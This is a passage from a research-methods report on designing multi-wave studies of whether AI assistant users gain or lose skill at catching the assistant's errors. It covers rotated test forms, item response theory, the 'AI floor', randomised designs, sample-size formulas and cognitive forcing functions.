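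To distinguish a loss of vigilance from a loss of skill, each wave can begin with a block of 100 short outputs, only five of them wrong, followed by the test in which half the outputs are wrong. The block comes first because users who had just seen 20 errors would be unusually alert. Five errors are too few to score one person, but 200 users would together make 1,000 judgements of wrong outputs. If the group's catch rate falls over the months in the first block but holds steady in the test, users have probably become less vigilant without losing skill.

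The test can also change the people who take it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that was present in 10% of displays. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays and told them the answer after each. For about half the students, every added display contained a T; for the rest, half the added displays did. In another experiment, which used two target letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter had appeared in the added displays. A test full of invented citations might likewise teach users to look for them. It is safer to include several classes of error, in the same mix in every wave, and to withhold the answers until after the last wave.

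Evaluators should also shuffle the items separately for each user, so that no item benefits more than the others from following a glaring error. One such error early in a test could lead a user to check everything after it more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a user who said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led to more checking.

### Putting several waves on one scale

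Evaluators test the same users on several scheduled occasions, called *test waves*. Users may remember items they have already seen, so each user needs new ones in every wave. For three waves, evaluators can write forms A, B and C with the same number of items of each class, the same length and errors of similar size. They then assign a third of the users to take the forms in the order ABC, a third in the order BCA and a third in the order CAB. If form B is harder than the others, it lowers the average score equally in every wave.

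Rotation works only if all the forms exist at the start. If evaluators write new items in month 6, they need a way to measure how hard those items are. *Item response theory* estimates people's ability and items' difficulty together from the same answers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a user answers an item correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

Here *θ* is the user's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the user has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The *discrimination*, *a*, is how steeply that chance rises with ability. If *a* is 1.5 and the user's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance is 82%. Items with a low *a* are poor measures of ability, because strong and weak users do almost equally well on them.

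The three-parameter form adds a minimum chance of success, *g*, for users who don't know the answer but may guess it:

*P* = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

Textbooks usually write *c* for this minimum, but this report uses *c* for the criterion. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also describes a four-parameter form, which allows for able people sometimes missing items they should get right.

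A scoring model fitted only to the wrong outputs would give a very high ability estimate to a user who flags everything. To reduce lucky guesses, evaluators can count an error as caught only if the user marks the faulty passage. They should also fit a second scale to the right outputs, where users succeed by accepting them. A user who has really improved will score higher on the first scale and no lower on the second. These models need a lot of data, so a firm with 60 users should probably give all items the same discrimination (*a*) instead of estimating it for each one.

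*Anchor items* make the waves comparable. An anchor item stays unchanged, but a random half of the users see it in month 0 and the other half see it in month 6. Suppose users catch 60% of the errors in month 0 and 50% in month 6, when most of the items are new. If the catch rate on the anchor items is 60% both times, the new items are harder. If it has also dropped to 50%, the users have probably got worse at catching errors.

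Anchors can't remove every *practice effect*, or improvement from having taken the test before. By month 6 a returning user knows how the test works, even if every item is new to her. A short practice session before the first wave would reduce this advantage, and comparing returning users with users who take their first test in month 6 can show how much of it remains.

Items can also leak when colleagues discuss them or someone pastes one into a chatbot. A leaked anchor would make users appear to improve. Evaluators should use many anchors and look for any whose catch rate jumps while the others stay level. They can replace such an item with a variant that has different names, dates and amounts, but they must measure the variant's difficulty separately.

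### The AI floor

A user taking the test at her desk might paste the contract and summary into an assistant and ask whether anything is wrong. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of such a shortcut the item's *AI floor*. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test called the SIAA Standard, so they stand to benefit if employers worry about the problem. Readers can check the mathematics for themselves.

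Suppose a user finds the error herself with probability *F*, and otherwise passes the item to an AI that finds the error with probability *g*. Her chance of success is *F* + (1 − *F*)*g*. This is the three-parameter model again, with the AI's success rate in place of the chance of a lucky guess.

The floor hides differences between people and reduces an item's *information*, which is how much the item helps to estimate a user's ability precisely. Peh and colleagues show that an item with a floor has 1 − *g*/*P* times the information it would have without one. For a user whose ability equals the item's difficulty, *F* is one half and *P* is (1 + *g*)/2, so this factor is (1 − *g*)/(1 + *g*). A test made of such items therefore needs (1 + *g*)/(1 − *g*) times as many items to be as precise as a test without the floor.

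| AI floor | Catch rate of a user who finds 40% alone | Catch rate of a user who finds 20% alone | Information kept | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 46% | 28% | 82% | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 70% | 60% | 33% | 3× |
| 0.9 | 94% | 92% | 5% | 19× |

With a floor of 0.9, a user could lose half her skill and her catch rate would fall by only two points. Floors this high are realistic for checking tasks. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a flawed draft and its source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs on two tasks. The contract item above would probably be just as easy for a current assistant.

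Evaluators can estimate the floor before any user sees the item by running the shortcut many times. If the AI fails in all *n* runs, the floor is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. With five runs that limit is 45%, and it takes 29 runs to bring it below 10%. Evaluators also need to try more than one shortcut. Of the 16 items that Peh and colleagues had written, ten seemed safe against a person who just pasted in the task, but only three of those ten were safe under every shortcut the researchers tried. These results come from simulated candidates and a single model, and the researchers had revised the items against that same model.

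A new model can raise or lower the floor, so evaluators must estimate it again after every update. If the floor rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the catch rate of a user who finds 40% of errors on her own rises from 52% to 76%, although she has learned nothing. The simplest way to measure change in the users themselves is to close all AI tools during the main test. If users normally check one assistant's work with another, evaluators can add a block that allows this and report its score separately.

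### When the assistant changes

Over six months, a vendor may replace the assistant's model several times. If evaluators save outputs from month 0 and reuse them in every test, the errors stay equally hard to spot, so any change in the catch rate comes from the users. But the saved errors gradually stop resembling those that users meet at work. The old model may have muddled dates, for example, while the new one leaves out clauses. Fresh outputs from the current model contain the kinds of errors users now meet, but these may be harder to spot than the old ones.

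A mix of the two avoids having to choose. In month 6, half the items could be saved outputs, used as anchors, and half could be fresh ones. The total change in the catch rate then splits into two parts:

(fresh in month 6 − saved in month 0) = (saved in month 6 − saved in month 0) + (fresh in month 6 − saved in month 6)

The first term on the right measures change in the users, because it compares their performance on the same errors at two times. The second measures change in the errors, because it compares the same users' performance on old and new errors at one time. In the table, users caught 60% of the saved errors in month 0, and their false-alarm rate stayed constant.

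| Saved errors caught in month 6 | Fresh errors caught in month 6 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | Users are as good as before, and the new errors are harder |
| 45% | 45% | Users have got worse, and the new errors are about as hard as the old |
| 45% | 60% | Users have got worse at the old errors, and either the new ones are easier or users have learned to spot them |

The bottom row is ambiguous because regular users have spent months with the newer models. Testing people who have never used the assistant can help resolve this. If they too catch more of the fresh errors than of the saved ones, the fresh errors are probably easier. If they find both equally hard, the regular users have probably learned what to look for.

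The split is fair only if the saved and fresh sets contain the same proportions of natural and planted errors. All outputs should also appear in the same plain format, since users might distrust a summary that looks like an older model wrote it. Some fresh items from month 6 can serve as saved items in month 12, for users who have not yet seen them. Each wave then shares items with the one before, so the evaluators can retire the oldest outputs and still score every wave on the same scale.

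## Whom to compare, and for how long

With rotated forms and saved outputs, evaluators can tell whether a group's catch rate really changed between two tests, but not why. Suppose the paralegal and her colleagues catch 60% of the errors in January and 66% in July. They may have learned from using the assistant, but their score could also have risen for several other reasons.

### Why a before-and-after score proves little

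People improve at a test by taking it. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the 75 participants who never asked for AI help placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute at first and 3.86 within an hour. They saw the solution after every puzzle, so a test that withholds the answers should produce a smaller gain. But even a tenth of that 90% improvement would raise a catch rate of 60% to about 65%.

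People also get better at their jobs with time, which researchers call *maturation*. A trainee who reads several hundred contracts between January and July would probably get better at reading them even without an assistant.

Saved outputs keep the test the same when the vendor changes the model, but users' experience still changes. If a new model arrives in April, the July score reflects three months with each model, and nobody can tell from the score which model caused the change.

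Dropout can change the average even if no individual's score does. Suppose 100 users average 60% in January, and the 30 who later leave averaged 50%. The 70 who stay averaged 64% in January, so if their scores don't change, the July average will be four points higher than January's. Losing that many people is realistic, since Rani and colleagues lost 28 of their 105 participants in only four weeks. Comparing the January and July scores of the same people removes this distortion, but it still leaves out the people who quit, perhaps because they were finding the work harder.

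A second group that takes the same tests on the same dates helps with all of these problems. If a group without the assistant improves by eight points and the paralegal's group by six, the assistant seems to have reduced her group's improvement by two points.

This works only if the groups were alike to begin with, so evaluators should assign people at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service operation, notes that agents with higher customer ratings may be less likely to use an AI assistant. A simple comparison of users with non-users there might therefore compare weaker staff with stronger staff.

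Randomly assigned groups still need a baseline test, because chance can put more of the skilled users in one group. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In one study, on trip planning, people's performance with unreliable AI seemed to depend on task complexity, but the pattern weakened substantially once Liu adjusted for baseline performance.

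Shaoshan Liu also uses a kind of placebo check. When the AI in a chess experiment became less reliable, the players' unaided performance should have stayed the same, and a drop would have pointed to some other cause. Evaluators at the law firm could similarly test paralegals on a task that never involves the assistant, such as checking invoices. If one group's scores fall on that task too, the assistant is probably not the reason.

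### Random access and the cost of withholding it

The most direct experiment gives the assistant to a random half of the staff. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment of this kind with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside email, document and meeting software. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time, so it had to leave out most of its staff, and a lottery was an easy way to choose who got one.

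The experiment measured how people spent their time and did not test whether they caught errors. But it shows that randomly assigning licences in real offices can fail to separate people who use AI from people who don't. Workers with a licence used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, and 10% of them never used it. Some workers in the comparison group obtained licences anyway, and anyone could use ChatGPT.

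Dillon and colleagues therefore report two effects. Assignment to the Copilot group reduced time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week, including people who ignored the tool. For *compliers*, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given it, they estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours. This second estimate attributes the whole saving to compliers, so it is too high if lighter users also saved time.

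The same two effects would matter for error detection. A firm deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the effect of assignment, because some of its staff will also ignore the tool. Someone who wants to know what regular use does to a person needs the effect on compliers.

Such an experiment is harder to run now, because few office workers are new to AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey estimate that 56% of US adults used generative AI by late 2025. Many people would have to give up a tool they already use to join the group without access. Their baseline scores would also reflect any effects of months of earlier use.

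When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure whether AI speeds up experienced programmers, some were unwilling to work without it. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. More developers than in its earlier experiment declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

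METR concluded that its data gave an unreliable picture of the speed-up, though it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Its method would not suit a study of skill anyway, because if the same person does some tasks with AI and some without, anything she learns or forgets while using AI affects her work without it. Evaluators have to assign each person to one condition for months. METR expects this to reduce the problem of withheld tasks but make participants harder to find.

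In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), frequent users in South Korea gave up language models for four consecutive working days and recorded every moment when they wanted one. Eleven people signed up, and 10 followed the rules closely enough to be included. Participants could install software to block the sites if they had trouble staying off them, could quit at any time, and were paid about $48.

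Participants found four days without an AI assistant bearable but unpleasant. They put tasks off until the study was over, abandoned some, and accepted lower standards in their writing. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer. Another said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. But some participants understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

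People can postpone their hardest tasks for four days, but not for six months. Oh and colleagues' participants were also volunteers who knew exactly when the study would end. Their experience suggests evaluators can reasonably ask users to spend a test session without AI, but it gives little reason to think heavy users would accept half a year without it.

Paying everyone the same amount to give up AI would fill the comparison group with people who hardly use it, whose skills are least likely to have changed over months of use. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen, hypothetical payment. Half would have accepted about $11, but the average amount users wanted was $124.50, and 12% refused even $500. Frequent users wanted the most.

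Instead of taking a tool away, a firm can delay access to a new one. It promises everyone the contract assistant and uses a lottery to decide who gets it in January and who gets it in July. Nobody has to give up ChatGPT for other work. Until July, the experiment compares people who have the assistant with people who don't. After that, both groups have it, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a full year of use.

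The result also depends on what the people without access do instead. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two comparison groups for tools that help people check claims. One practises checking claims without AI, and the other spends the time on something unrelated. Trattner gives an invented example in which people later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no practice. A study would find no effect if it compared the AI users only with people who practised without AI, and a ten-point benefit if it compared them only with people who didn't practise. In the law firm, paralegals who wait for the assistant go on summarising contracts themselves, so they correspond to the group that practises without AI.

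### Encouragement and interface features

If everyone already has the assistant, evaluators can still encourage a random half to use it more, for example with reminders or a bigger usage allowance. Wu and colleagues offered cheap hints, which worked in a similar way. The average number of requests doubled, but requests varied so much between people that the increase passed only a lenient statistical test.

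Evaluators can estimate the effect of the extra use by dividing encouragement's effect on the catch rate by its effect on use, as Dillon and colleagues did with licences. This assumes that encouragement affects error detection only by increasing use. A training session that also explained how to check outputs would break that assumption, while a simple reminder probably would not. The estimate applies to people whose use depends on encouragement, who may differ from those who would use the assistant all day regardless.

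Another approach is to randomise a feature of the assistant rather than how much people use it. One group might see the sources before the answer, and the other group the answer first. This is the easiest experiment for a developer to run, because software companies routinely compare versions of a product this way and nobody loses access. Such experiments can also run for months. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different types of AI feedback. This kind of experiment shows which version is better for users' skills, but not whether either group is better off than people who don't use the assistant.

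Fan explains that randomising access to AI, or even its interface, does not randomise how people use it. An experimenter can randomly assign someone to get answers or hints, but that person still decides how much of the thinking to do. A user given hints can click through them passively until the answer appears, while a user given a complete answer can check every line. Of the experiments Fan reviewed, three randomised the interface and several others randomised access, but none randomised how people divided the work with the AI.

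Contractor and Reyes found differences between kinds of AI use, but these can't show cause because the students chose their own habits. Fan recommends assigning the interface at random, then using conversation records to check whether it changed what people did. If the group that sees sources first never opens them, a null result is weak evidence about whether reading sources builds skill.

Fan calls the wider problem the *stock–formation gap*. Companies' usage records cover millions of conversations, but they mostly show people using skills they already have (the stock). Experiments measure how skills form, but they rarely include more than a thousand people. Randomising an interface inside a widely used product and testing a sample of its users would combine the two approaches.

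### Long-standing and new users

A developer short of time could compare people who have used the assistant for six months with people who have just started. Anthropic (2026) made this comparison among users of Claude and found that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the gap remained after adjustment for the type of task, the model and the country.

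These results concern getting good answers, which is different from noticing bad ones. The comparison also can't show that experience caused the gap. People who got poor results in their first weeks may have quit, so the users remaining after six months would look better even if nobody had learned anything. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways the records don't show.

The comparison is more useful if the developer tests all newcomers and retests them six months later. The developer can then check how the people who stayed scored at the start. If they already caught 65% of errors as beginners, a 65% catch rate among long-standing users is not evidence of learning.

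| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random access or none | The effect of having the assistant | The comparison group uses other AI, and heavy users refuse to join | The tool is new and licences are scarce |
| Delayed access | The same, until the waiting group gets the tool | No comparison group afterwards | A firm is introducing the tool in stages |
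| Random encouragement | The effect of extra use on people who respond to encouragement | Use may change so little that the study needs thousands of people | Everyone already has access |
| Random interface | The effect of a feature on people who use the assistant anyway | No comparison with people who don't use it | The developer controls the product |
| Long-standing and new users | Differences worth investigating | Different kinds of people start early and stay | Any time |

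Randomising the interface is the best of these designs for a developer whose product is already widely used. If a firm is about to introduce a new tool, delayed access is better because it can show the effect of using the tool compared with not using it.

### When to test

Five test waves can cover both early and lasting changes. Evaluators give the baseline test before any participant knows which group they are in.

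| Wave | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Measure each user's starting skill |
| Month 1 | Catch rapid changes, such as a loss of trust after early mistakes |
| Month 3 | See whether those changes last once the assistant is routine |
| Month 6 | Make the main comparison between groups |
| Month 9 (follow-up) | See whether a difference lasts after both groups have had the same version for three months |

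A single test after one month could be misleading because people use a new tool differently at first. In the study by Dillon and colleagues, weekly use of Copilot peaked at 55% of licensed workers soon after they got it, and held steady at about 37% over the last two months.

In a delayed-access study, evaluators can also use the follow-up to check whether the first group's result repeats. If the waiting group gets the assistant just after the month 6 test, it will have had three months of use by month 9. Evaluators can then compare its change over those three months with the first group's change between baseline and month 3. Similar changes in both groups would make it less likely that the first result depended on the particular season or model.

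Each wave should include one session with AI help and one without. In the first, users judge the assistant's outputs, some of which are wrong. In the second, they do a few comparable tasks themselves, which measures their unaided skill and can reveal a decline from lack of practice. The group that works without the assistant should also do both sessions.

The order of these sessions can distort the results. Trattner describes an experiment in which two groups judged four health claims with AI answers on screen, then four without. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. The AI's answers were always correct, so losing them surely lowered accuracy. But the claims without AI always came last, so some of the fall may reflect tiredness, and nobody can separate the two causes afterwards.

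Holding the sessions on separate days avoids most of this problem. It also keeps users from starting the session without AI just after losing the assistant, which is when Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more often. If both sessions must be held on one day, a random half of the users should do the session without AI first, so that tiredness affects both scores equally on average.

The sessions should otherwise be as similar as possible. In a dataset that Fan examined, 181 students scored far higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

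Repeated tests give users practice in catching errors. To measure the effect of this practice, evaluators can have a random fifth of each group skip the tests in months 1 and 3. If these users do as well in month 6 as the others, the extra tests probably had little effect. Evaluators should also record the date of every model update and avoid testing in the days after one. In the chess data that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed, performance dropped sharply when the AI became less reliable, then partly recovered as players adapted.

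Withholding the correct answers until the last wave protects the later tests, but it would be wrong if a user might act on a planted falsehood, such as one about a medicine. Trattner advises giving necessary corrections promptly, at the same time in every group, and treating them as part of the experiment.

### How many people the study needs

The number of people depends heavily on how many errors each of them sees. For two groups of equal size, each with a baseline and a later test, the number needed in each group is

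*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *s*² (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference between the groups that the study should be able to detect, *s* is the standard deviation of users' scores, and *r* is the correlation between their baseline and later scores. Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) sets out this formula for medical trials. The baseline test multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − *r*², so it roughly halves that number if *r* is 0.7.

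Suppose users catch 60% of errors on average, their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the evaluators want to detect a difference of 5 points. Scores vary more than true catch rates do, because luck plays a part in a short test. With *m* wrong outputs per wave, the variance of the scores is

*s*² = 0.15² + (0.60 × 0.40) / *m*

The first part comes from real differences between people, and the second comes from luck. If people's true catch rates keep the same order and spread over the six months, only luck lowers the correlation between two tests, so *r* = 0.15² / *s*².

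With 20 wrong outputs, *s*² is 0.0225 + 0.0120 = 0.0345 and *r* is 0.65. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.0345 × 0.575 / 0.0025, or about 125 people per group. Rani and colleagues used two wrong outputs in each part of a session. With only two, *s*² rises to 0.1425, *r* drops to 0.16, and the study needs about 870 people per group.

| Wrong outputs per wave | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation *r* | People per group | Recruits per group if 70% stay |
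|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 points | 0.16 | 872 | 1,246 |
| 10 | 22 points | 0.48 | 224 | 320 |
| 20 | 19 points | 0.65 | 125 | 179 |
| 40 | 17 points | 0.79 | 68 | 98 |

With longer tests, a study needs fewer participants, but each of them spends more time on it. At two minutes per output, a test with 20 wrong and 20 right outputs takes 80 minutes, and five waves take almost seven hours. Users are more likely to keep coming back if the test counts as paid work.

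The assumption that skill stays stable is probably too optimistic, since the study is meant to test whether skills change. In 20 medical trials, most of which asked patients to rate their own health, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between baseline and follow-up, and lower correlations when the tests were further apart. Catch rates may behave differently, but if *r* is 0.50, the study with 20 wrong outputs would need about 163 people per group instead of 125. The formula for *s*² also slightly overstates the role of luck, because it treats everyone as if they caught exactly 60% of errors. Correcting this alone would lower the figure from 125 to about 114.

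The real effect may also be smaller than 5 points, which is 0.27 standard deviations of the test scores in this example. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because real use is more varied than use in short experiments. To detect effects of that size, a study with 20 wrong outputs would need between 225 and 900 people per group.

Encouragement designs need far more people. If reminders turn an extra quarter of users into heavy users, and heavy use lowers the catch rate by 5 points, the groups will differ by only 1.25 points on average. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference a quarter as large takes 16 times as many people, or about 2,000 per group.

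To allow for dropout, evaluators divide the number of users they need by the share they expect to stay. If they need 125 per group and expect 70% to take the month 6 test, they must recruit 125 / 0.7 = 179 per group. They should estimate that share from a pilot with similar people. In the study that Trattner describes, 474 of 552 participants (86%) returned after about eight days, and a six-month study will probably lose more. Recruiting extra people restores precision but doesn't remove bias, since those who leave may still differ from those who stay.

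The figures also assume that users are independent. Colleagues in the same office share tips about the assistant's mistakes, and someone with early access may pass tips to those who are waiting. Assigning whole teams to the same group reduces this mixing but requires more people, because members of a team tend to resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of a team and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each group needs about 181 people instead of 125.

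### Analysing the results

The sample-size formula uses one score per person. A better analysis uses every judgement, with a model similar to one that Trattner proposes. For each wrong output that a user sees at baseline or in month 6,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*·*G* + *γ*·*T* + *δ*·*G*·*T* + *u* + *v*

Here *p* is the chance that the user catches the error, *u* is the user's ability, and *v* is how easy the error is to catch. *G* is 1 for users with the assistant and 0 for the others, and *T* is 0 at baseline and 1 in month 6. The study's main estimate is the *group-by-time* term, *δ*, which measures how much more or less the users with the assistant changed than the others. The other waves have their own time terms.

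Suppose both groups catch 60% of errors at baseline, and in month 6 the group with the assistant catches 57% and the other group catches 62%. Ignoring differences between users and items, *δ* is about −0.21. Few readers can interpret that number, so evaluators should convert it into a difference of 5 percentage points. To do this, they calculate each user's predicted chance of catching each error and average the chances.

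The terms *u* and *v* are *random effects*, which treat the users and errors in the study as samples from larger populations. Many analyses do this for users but not for errors. Suppose the assistant's effect on detection varies between errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 20 errors in the study, that variation adds 8/√20, or 1.8 points, to the standard error of the average effect, however many people take part. With 100 errors, spread over five rotated forms, it adds 0.8 points. A study that gives all its users the same 20 errors may therefore estimate the effect precisely for those errors but not for errors in general.

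The same kind of model can separate skill from suspicion. Evaluators fit it to right and wrong outputs together to predict whether the user flags each one, and they replace the logarithm with *z*, the function used to calculate *d′*. They add a variable that is +½ for wrong outputs and −½ for right ones. Its coefficient is *d′*, and the constant is −*c*. By letting both vary with group and time, evaluators can see whether the assistant changed users' sensitivity, their criterion or both.

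Evaluators should keep everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, including people who never opened the assistant. Removing the people who never opened it would undo the randomisation, because those who ignore a tool are not a random sample. The model can still use the waves people completed before dropping out. Its estimates are unbiased if dropout depends only on things the evaluators have recorded, such as earlier scores.

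That condition may fail, so it is worth calculating how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Suppose the assistant appears to lower the catch rate by 5 points, and 30% of the comparison group missed the last test. If those missing users would have scored 10 points below what the model predicts, the comparison group's true average is 3 points lower than estimated, and the effect shrinks to 2 points. The evaluators then have to judge whether a shortfall that large is plausible, and giving some of the missing users a short test would help.

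Few studies will be large enough to measure effects in subgroups reliably. Ehsan and colleagues' observations in cancer care suggest that novices and experts may respond differently to months of AI use, so a firm might want to compare the two. If half the users are novices, detecting a 5-point difference between the effects on novices and experts takes about 500 people per group, four times as many as detecting a 5-point effect overall. Evaluators should choose one or two such comparisons before they see any data and treat the rest as ideas for later studies.

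### Making "no change" a possible finding

A study may find no statistically significant difference because it was too small, so that result doesn't show that the groups are the same. To conclude that the assistant makes no important difference, evaluators must set an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, before the study begins. If the law firm's assistant gets 20 of every 100 summaries wrong, a fall of 5 percentage points in the catch rate lets one more faulty summary per 100 into the files. The firm might decide to accept that increase, but not a larger one.

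The groups count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. With 125 people per group and the assumptions above, the interval extends about 2.9 points on either side of the estimate.

| Estimated effect on the catch rate | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −3.9 to +1.9 | No important change |
| −2.5 points | −5.4 to +0.4 | Undecided |
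| −4 points | −6.9 to −1.1 | A decline, which may or may not be important |

Inconclusive results are common. In the study that Trattner describes, one group saw the evidence before the AI's verdict and another saw the verdict first. Eight days later, the evidence-first group did slightly worse at assessing new claims without AI. The difference just missed statistical significance, but an equivalence test with a 5-point margin did not establish that the groups were equivalent either.

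If the assistant has no effect, a study with 125 people per group has about a 75% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. An 80% chance requires about 136 people per group. A firm that handles riskier contracts might tolerate a change of only 3 points, and would need about 380 people per group for the same 80% chance.

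## Testing whether forced thinking builds lasting skill

One kind of feature that a developer could randomise, the *cognitive forcing function*, is aimed directly at error detection. It is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting an AI output. For example, the paralegal might have to enter a contract's renewal date herself before the assistant's summary appears. Steps like this have helped people resist wrong advice in some experiments, but the best-known experiments lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, and nobody tested the participants afterwards without the step. Three months of forced thinking might teach the paralegal to check without the step, or she might check only while it is there.

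### From medical time-outs to AI interfaces

The idea of forcing people to think comes from medicine, where misdiagnosis often results from bias or from putting the findings together badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes two remedies. Medical schools can teach doctors about common biases in the hope of improving their later decisions. Hospitals can interrupt the decision itself with a checklist, a pause called a diagnostic time-out, or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis. These interruptions are the original cognitive forcing functions, and studies of diagnosis suggest that they improve accuracy more than the teaching does.

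Buçinca and her co-authors suspected that users of AI had a similar problem. People form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow it accordingly, seldom weighing each suggestion and its explanation. An explanation can therefore raise their trust even if they haven't examined it. The table shows four ways to interrupt this habit and an obvious way a tired user could defeat each one.

| Type | What the user does | How it might help | How a user could defeat it |
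|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Commits to an answer, sees the AI's answer, then keeps or changes her own | A disagreement shows her what to examine | Enter anything to reach the AI's answer |
| Wait | Sees the AI's answer only after a delay | She may form her own view in the meantime | Look at something else |
| On request | Clicks a button if she wants the AI's answer | She may settle easy cases alone | Click every time |
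| Say why it might be wrong | Names a weakness or a hidden assumption before accepting the answer | She has to read the answer closely | Repeat a stock objection |

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three types on a task that needs no expertise. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the AI had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

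Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately with an explanation, and some of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of the forcing designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, each of whom tried two randomly chosen designs in a session of about 15 minutes.

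| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when they saw wrong advice. Overall accuracy did not change. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, so a small loss on the many correct suggestions cancelled a large gain on the few wrong ones.

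If any departure from the AI's choice counts as a flag, these figures give a rough *d′* of 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, and the criterion falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. With forcing, participants were therefore somewhat better at telling bad suggestions from good ones, but also readier to reject both. Reporting only the reduction in overreliance would have missed the second change.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation across ratings, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly in performance or popularity, so the results don't show, for example, that answering first works better than waiting.

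The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored above the median, forcing cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a change that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is weak, because both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points. There is stronger evidence that people who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others had no clear preference.

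### Forcing with language models

Unlike a meal, which has one right answer, a language model's output may include a plan and several pages of text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced thinking on such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed five AI plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes, along with the draft that followed from each plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

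One group had to choose a step in each plan and say what the AI had assumed in taking it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether that feedback mentioned the planted error.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered what-ifs accepted it most often. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. So the experiment is stronger evidence that the wording of a forcing question matters than that forcing helps. Asking both questions did not clearly improve detection either, although participants rated the combination most helpful.

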